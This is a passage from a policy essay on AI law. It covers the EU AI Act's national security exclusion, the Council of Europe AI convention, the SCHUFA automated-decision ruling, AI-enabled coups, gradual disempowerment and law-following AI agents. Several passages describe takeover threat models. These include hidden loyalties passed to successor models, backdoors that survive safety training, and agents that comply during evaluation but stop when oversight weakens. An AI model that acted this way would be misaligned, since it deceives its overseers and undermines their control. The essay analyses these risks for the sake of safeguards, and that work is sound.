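Many systems have both civil and military uses. Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition software to a police force and an intelligence service. The Act covers the software because the company did not sell it exclusively for national security, and the police must follow the rules. The intelligence service may use the same software without following them. If an army later uses a hospital's scheduling software to organise supply convoys, that use is exempt too.

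In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects outside developers who serve both civilian and national security customers to need two versions of their software, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. I doubt many will make both, since intelligence services can buy the compliant version. If I am right, the Act would unintentionally improve some military software, which would come with a stop button and a manual, though nobody would be required to use either.

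She also thinks the exclusion may conflict with earlier rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In a 2020 case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the court held that EU law still applies when a government makes private companies handle data for national security. Only activities the state carries out entirely by itself fall outside EU law. The Act's exclusion is not limited to those activities. The court's reading of the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

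The boundary of "national security" is also unclear. The court has defined it as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, but EU law defines "public security", which the Act does cover, in much the same terms. Threats to national security are supposed to be more serious and more specific, but a developer selling a system can't know how serious a threat its customers will use it against. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus scandal, in which European governments invoked national security after using spyware on phones, as a sign of how far some of them may stretch the term.

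### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has also written a treaty on AI. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed.

The convention's Article 5 comes closer than anything in the AI Act to protecting collective self-determination. Parties must take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Other articles require oversight of AI systems, accountability for harm the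 systems do to human rights and democracy, and remedies for people whose rights are violated.

Letting software make decisions that belong to parliament would be hard for a government to reconcile with Article 5. But "seek to ensure" only requires countries to try, and each country chooses its own measures. The treaty sets up a conference where the parties discuss their progress, but it does not create a court.

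The AI convention does not cover defence. Parties also need not apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that these activities will still respect international law and democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exemption hard to justify, since the much older European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. A country can therefore still lose a case in Strasbourg over its intelligence service's use of AI, even where the AI convention does not apply.

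The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later Albania became the 21st signatory, while its Constitutional Court was still considering the case about Diella. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe, which the Union is not. In late June the Dutch government's Treaty Database gave no date of entry into force for the Union, so the treaty evidently still needed more ratifications. It is unconfirmed whether it has received enough since.

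### When a score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks the article into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

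The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for organisations to avoid the "solely" condition just by putting a human at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that lenders made the decisions. When the data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, OQ sued.

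The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted from the judgment in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The CJEU accepted this finding and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to applicants because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

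Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent the case back for the German court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring met the conditions for such an exception.

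### Applying the test to a commander

The SCHUFA rule does not apply to commanders' decisions or to most of what ministers do. The GDPR does not cover defence or, within limits set by the CJEU, national security, and a decision to go to war or raise a tax is not a decision about one person's data. A minister who refused residence permits on the basis of a score, however, might well fall under the rule. The judgment is still useful as an analogy, because the court considered what the human's involvement changed, not just whether a human was involved.

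If Abraham's sources were right about how Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets, a court that reasoned as in SCHUFA would probably treat Lavender's listing of a person as the decision. It probably would not if analysts examined each target independently, as the Israeli military says. In the case of the school in Minab, the known mistake was in an old file, not a machine's recommendation, so the test would not apply even if nobody checked the file.

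When a system is accurate, the phrase "in almost all cases" can cover both careful review and automatic approval. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. One commander reviews each recommendation carefully, rejects 15 of the wrong ones and approves the other 985. Another approves all 1,000 unread. Their approval rates are 98.5 and 100 per cent, so both accept the software's recommendation in almost all cases, although only the first caught any errors. As the software improves, the two rates will get closer.

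A better test is whether the commander would have decided differently if the software had recommended something else and the facts had stayed the same. If so, the recommendation in effect determined the decision. But if she would have noticed that the building was a clinic whatever the software reported, she made the decision herself, even if she agrees with the software 99 times out of 100. Nobody can observe this in a single case, but an army can estimate it by planting errors in exercises, and an investigator can ask what she looked at besides the recommendation.

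The same question applies to a minister. A minister who has no other advice and signs the award for whichever bid the software ranks first has let the software decide. A losing bidder in Albania would have a stronger case if Albanian courts reasoned this way than if they looked only for an official's signature. But if civil servants assess the bids without seeing the ranking and usually reach the same result, the minister may accept nearly every recommendation the software makes and still be making the decisions.

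Ministers also nearly always accept their civil servants' recommendations, and nobody concludes that the civil servants have taken over the ministers' job. But a parliamentary committee can question a civil servant about her reasons, and she can be disciplined for bad ones. The court in SCHUFA was worried about a case where nobody had to give reasons.

Under Article 22, when a score counts as the decision, the practice is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the agency that produced the score must give the person an explanation. If the same rule applied in war, an army whose commander approved strikes without reading the recommendations would have failed to provide the human decision it promised. Whoever produced the recommendations, including a software company, would have to help explain them. The commander would still have to answer for approving the strikes and could not use the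 analogy to plead that the machine had decided.

### Duties on the maker and duties on the overseer

The AI Act works mostly through duties on companies and organisations, and there is a good case for this. An overseer cannot press a stop button that the manufacturer never installed, or understand a system that came without a usable manual. Inspectors can check for both before the system harms anyone, but they cannot check in advance whether an official will be paying attention. It also seems fairer to put the duties on those who can change the system, because the operator has the least power over it and, as Elish warned, tends to get the blame.

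The Union made these duties binding law, while other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Nathalie Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The American bills on autonomous weapons contain no comparable penalty.

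The main criticism is that an organisation could comply with the Act while its overseer approves whatever appears on her screen. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for saying little about the overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act improved on the draft by obliging deployers, in Article 26, to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But this duty falls on the organisation, and the overseer still does not have to give reasons, spend a minimum time on a case or record what she checked.

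*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, illustrates the problem with the example of a doctor who overrides a confident recommendation from an AI system. It asks whether her hospital could show, six months later, what she saw on the screen, how confident the system was and which version of the model she was using. A record that she clicked "override" would show none of this. The Act does require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and for remote biometric identification the logs must name the people who verified each match. For other systems, the Act is much less specific about what the logs must record about the human.

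Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain what role a high-risk system played in it. This may expose an overseer who cannot say why she agreed with the system's output. However, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a ministry may face weaker penalties than a company.

The Act may already contain the basis for a stricter rule. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to use the tests to choose suitable safeguards. If a provider relies on human reviewers to catch the system's errors, Article 9 could reasonably require it to test how many they catch, much as Green proposes for government algorithms. The Act does not state this requirement, but the technical standards could. Legislators gave the delay in those standards as one reason for waiting until December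 2027.

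## Law-following AI and the concentration of power

Most of the rules described so far are meant to keep a person in control of a machine. They offer little protection when the person in control is the danger. A president could have a perfectly obedient AI system, for example, while citizens have no say in how he uses it. Until now, a president has needed thousands of people to carry out his orders, and sometimes enough of them have refused.

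### Why rulers need people who can refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025 and credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their orders only passively.

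One person's refusal is rarely enough to stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so China's leaders replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people or more. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once or when the ruler has little time to replace them.

AI could weaken this check even if each system were as likely to refuse as the officer it replaced. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 40 officers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 40 obey is about 1.5 per cent. If 40 copies of one AI model replace them, the chance that all 40 obey could be close to 90 per cent, because copies given the same order tend to respond the same way. The gap is smaller in practice, since officers influence one another and rulers choose them partly for loyalty.

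### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The group might be a head of state and his allies, or the leaders of an AI company.

The most visible way to concentrate power with AI is to make the systems openly loyal to one leader. A president could have AI systems built for the army and the civil service that obey him personally, and justify this as respect for the chain of command. Once these systems did enough of the work, he could ignore a court or cancel an election without needing many people to cooperate.

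Loyalty can also be hidden. A company executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy could train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armies might eventually install corrupted systems even though none of their own staff had tampered with them. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" to show that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, though keeping a whole political plan hidden would be harder.

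Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to systems much stronger than anyone else's. They could use these systems to plan the coup, break into military networks or design weapons, and their opponents would have no comparable systems to help detect or resist them.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each of these risks. They say developers should prohibit help with coups in both their models' instructions and their government contracts. Independent auditors should examine models and training data for hidden loyalties, and strong security should prevent tampering. Developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, including the other branches of government. Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should be able to direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

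Using several suppliers offers only limited protection. Four independently built models, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, would still all obey about 66 per cent of the time. One model that refused 99 per cent of unlawful orders would be a better check than the 40 officers, but a single hidden flaw could defeat it. An army therefore needs both reliable refusal and more than one kind of system. Sharing capabilities also creates risk, because each additional group with access to a system that can break into military networks might misuse it or have it stolen.

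The argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind and armies still consist mostly of people. But there is plenty of historical support for its central premise, that seizing and holding power takes the cooperation of many people.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. The argument runs roughly like this:

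1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work.
2. As AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens, and people have less influence over the institutions.
3. Institutions that keep people in important roles lose out to competitors that don't, so opting out is costly.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. For instance, companies that need few workers may use their wealth to change the laws that protected those workers.
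5. If this continues, people may permanently lose the ability to steer their societies.

A government that depends on taxes from wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue came from data centres, it would need them less. Oil states are a partial precedent, since many tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

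One objection is that people could share the benefits without working, by owning shares in the companies that run the AI or by voting to tax them. The reply is that this depends on institutions continuing to respect property and votes. Pensioners do well in many democracies without working, but those states still need pensioners' children to work, and need police officers and soldiers who have parents of their own.

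Another objection is that AI systems that follow their users' intentions would warn people and help them organise. But companies and ministries will deploy many of the most powerful systems, and a system can follow a ministry's intentions even when the ministry no longer serves the public. Other critics think it is more likely that a few people will hold power than that no humans will.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios and notes that the scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Progress since early 2025 makes that assumption easier to accept, but it does not establish that institutions will drift away from people. Even the critical *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that AI would remove this constraint if it made human labour obsolete.

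The claim that citizens would lose bargaining power seems considerably stronger than the claim that all humans would permanently lose control. Such a loss of bargaining power is also harder to address by law than a coup, because every step could be legal. A rule against unlawful orders would not stop a parliament from lawfully automating its army and tax office, which would leave it with little reason to listen to voters.

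### The duty to disobey

Soldiers have to obey lawful orders, but following orders does not excuse every crime. Under Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a soldier charged with a war crime can use a superior's order as a defense only if he was legally obliged to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

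The best-known explanation of "manifestly" comes from an Israeli case. In October 1956 border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens of Israel who were coming home to the village of Kafr Qasim, unaware that a curfew had begun. The court convicted several of the policemen and described a manifestly unlawful order as one with a "black flag" flying over it. Officers in some neighbouring villages received similar orders but did not shoot. The punishment for obeying was fairly mild, since all of the convicted men were free by 1960.

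The duty to refuse is clearest when soldiers are ordered to shoot unarmed villagers, but coups rarely start with such an order. Soldiers are more likely to be ordered to guard a building under an emergency decree, and they can't easily find out whether the decree is valid. A soldier who refuses also risks punishment if the order turns out to be lawful. In 1995 Michael New, an American army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia because he believed the order was illegal. A military judge ruled that it was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

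Even mentioning the duty to refuse illegal orders can be politically risky. In November 2025, Senators Kelly and Slotkin and four other members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, reminded troops in a video that they could refuse such orders. President Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into Kelly, a retired navy captain.

An AI system has no career to lose by refusing an unlawful order and no fear of prison for obeying one, so its response depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

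### AI agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They think the case for this is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

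In one imagined case, a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human team might have carried out the order too, but the president would have had to worry that a member would refuse or talk to a journalist.

Another case shows why punishment afterwards may not be enough. A prison warden withholds medicine from a prisoner who insulted a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. American civil rights law lets the prisoner sue a human warden but not an AI agent, because the agent is not a "person" under that law. The state may also be immune. Congress could change the rules on immunity, but compensation would not repair the prisoner's eyesight, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test agents before giving them such jobs.

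Proposals for law-following AI would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this to Spanish law, which already recognises certain entities without legal personality. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that treating agents as bearers of duties would distract from the companies that make them. The original proposal partly answers this by making developers and users responsible for ensuring that their agents follow the law.

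**Which laws.** O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they would let an agent take some legal risk rather than obey every rule perfectly. This seems sensible, because people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. But the list leaves room for dispute. For example, an emergency decree may look like a minor administrative matter even though somebody could later use it to close a parliament.

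An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach odd conclusions and act on them thousands of times a day. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider having it predict how a court would rule. The agent should base this prediction only on the law, and not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind a government never reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on in those cases.

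Presidents also claim authority to interpret the law. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal interpretations as controlling. An AI agent under the same rule would refuse an unlawful order only until a government lawyer wrote an opinion declaring it lawful. If a statute required agents to disregard such opinions, the president could argue that Congress was intruding on his powers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether he would be right. They also warn against giving one judge control of every government AI agent at once, and suggest that randomly selected panels of judges from around the country could settle disputes.

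Law-following agents do not protect against a ruler who controls the legislature. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it, after police had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against it. Agents that followed that government's laws would have served the dictatorship. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the danger of repression under authoritarian governments but do not solve it. Tying agents to a constitution or to human rights treaties would help, but they would then have to interpret much broader and vaguer texts.

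### Checking that an agent will refuse

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the government should verify before deployment that an agent will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. Congress could enforce this by making official acts void if they come from an agent that has not passed the test. This would work well for a subpoena or a regulation, but not for a missile strike, because voiding the strike would not undo the damage.

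Testers could give the agent a mix of realistic unlawful orders and lawful orders that look suspicious, then count how often it obeys the unlawful ones and refuses the lawful ones. Wrongful refusals matter because an autonomous weapon that refuses to engage a lawful target could get its own side's soldiers killed. Good tests are hard to write because laws differ between countries, test questions can leak into training data, and there are few court rulings on coups to check answers against. An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. Hernandez Delgado worries about agents that appear to comply during evaluation and stop when oversight weakens.

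*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" that relies less on the model's character. A separate component, called a legal interlock, checks each act against machine-readable rules before the agent can carry it out. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or forward it to another control system. Software that uses machine learning may make the result stricter but may never turn a denial into permission. For designated kinds of force, several officers' interlocks must each approve. If a drone loses contact, it may act only within limits the commander set before launch.

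Rules outside the model can make its behaviour more consistent. Blycha and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based layer for government advice cut the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among ten models from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. That layer answered questions and did not control weapons. Blycha and colleagues are still awaiting simulation results for their own architecture and leave its use in lethal weapons to a later paper.

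The interlock enforces whatever rules its owner adopts. In the military examples, the armed forces write the rules of engagement and the mission plan, so the interlock would mainly stop a drone from departing from its commanders' orders. If those commanders wanted to surround a parliament, the interlock could help them do so precisely. It would protect the public only if the law gave a veto to someone outside the chain of command.

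### Armed drones outside a parliament

Suppose a president faces a midnight vote that would remove him from office. At 6 p.m. he declares an emergency, claiming that armed extremists have entered the parliament building. An administrative court upholds the decree at 7 p.m. At 8 p.m. the duty judge of the constitutional court suspends it, but the government denies that one judge can do this. At 9 p.m. a general orders an AI system to surround the building with armed drones and fire on anyone who tries to enter.

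The courts disagree about the decree, but no plausible decree would permit firing on unarmed members of parliament on their way to vote. The system should refuse that part of the order however it expects the courts to rule. The order to surround the building is harder to judge, because the extremists might be real.

| Response | If the president is lying | If the extremists are real | Main weakness |
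|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to deploy | Parliament can vote unless he finds people to stop it | Police and soldiers must protect the building without the drones | The system may block a lawful defence |
| Wait for the courts to agree | Parliament can vote if the wait lasts past midnight | The attackers gain hours | The clock may decide the outcome |
| Refer the order to another authority | Parliament is safe if that authority is independent | The drones may deploy within minutes | Someone has to choose the authority in advance |

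A drone's refusal to surround the parliament does not decide the parliament's fate, even though it looks like a machine overruling a human. The president can still give the order to human soldiers, who can decide whether to obey, as long as the country has enough of them. If drones were the country's only effective force, a refusal would be a veto, and a mistaken one could leave a parliament undefended.

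Delay was useful in Seoul because the lawmakers needed only a few hours. A system could imitate the slow soldiers by asking for the order in writing and waiting for confirmation. But it should do this openly, since a system that secretly stalled whenever it disagreed would be hard to trust in a war. Delay could also help the president. If the drones had already surrounded the building at 6 p.m., waiting for the courts before withdrawing them would work in his favour.

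Referring the order to the general's superior would achieve little, because his superior is the president. The speaker of the parliament is more independent of the president but has an obvious interest in the vote. A judge drawn by lot from a list that parliament approved earlier would be a better choice, though perhaps the speaker could also approve a purely defensive deployment. The statute should also set a default for when nobody answers, because the president might cut the judge's telephone line. For armed deployment against a parliament, that default should be refusal.

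The best response is probably to combine these. The system would refuse to fire on members, keep the armed drones at their base, refer the rest of the order to the judge at once, and record what it had done. It could meanwhile send an unarmed drone to look for the extremists, if it shared the pictures with parliament and the court as well as the general.

In September 1993, Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament by decree. The Constitutional Court ruled against him and parliament voted to remove him, but he stayed in office. In early October, armed supporters of parliament attacked Moscow's television centre. The army hesitated, and the defence minister wanted a written order before tanks shelled the parliament building. An AI system ordered to defend the television centre and then to shell the parliament would have had good reason to obey the first order and refuse the second, even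 though both came from the same president.

A system that refuses its commander reduces human control in the ordinary sense. The justification is that elected representatives set the limit in advance, as they do for human soldiers, and the commander never had the right to go beyond it. This works well for clear limits, such as a ban on firing at legislators. In cases the legislators did not foresee, the system's interpretation of the law determines whether the order is carried out, and the people who trained it gain some of the power the commander loses. So the list of orders it must refuse should be short and public, and a refusal should never entitle it to act against the government on its own, for instance by locking the president out of his communications.

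### What companies and governments have adopted

AI companies have gone further than governments. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 instructs the model to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have traditionally needed. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector but may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it, which is close to the limit on refusal suggested above. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company may train specialised ones differently. *Law-Following AI* notes that OpenAI's published rules tell its models to "[c]omply with applicable laws". Both companies can change their rules without a legislature's approval.

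In Europe, the second draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider. Asking developers to assess this tendency is weaker than requiring their models to refuse illegal orders. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and written records whenever that accountability passes to someone else. These requirements would help an inquiry after a coup attempt but would not stop drones from taking part in one.

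Among the American proposals, Senator Kelly's bill comes closest to requiring law-following AI, since it would require autonomous weapons to comply with the law. But it makes commanders and operators responsible for compliance, and they may be the ones giving the unlawful order. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump took the opposite approach, asking for AI that respects the chain of command. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would help little, since the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful.

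Congress could use the defence bill to forbid the defence department to buy any armed system that would use force against Congress, the courts or polling stations on the orders of the executive alone. This narrow rule would not require Congress to settle every question about law-following AI. Testers outside the department could give the systems simulated orders and report failures to both parties' leaders in Congress. The rule would need an exception for defending those places against a real attack, and somebody outside the executive would have to approve any use of that exception.
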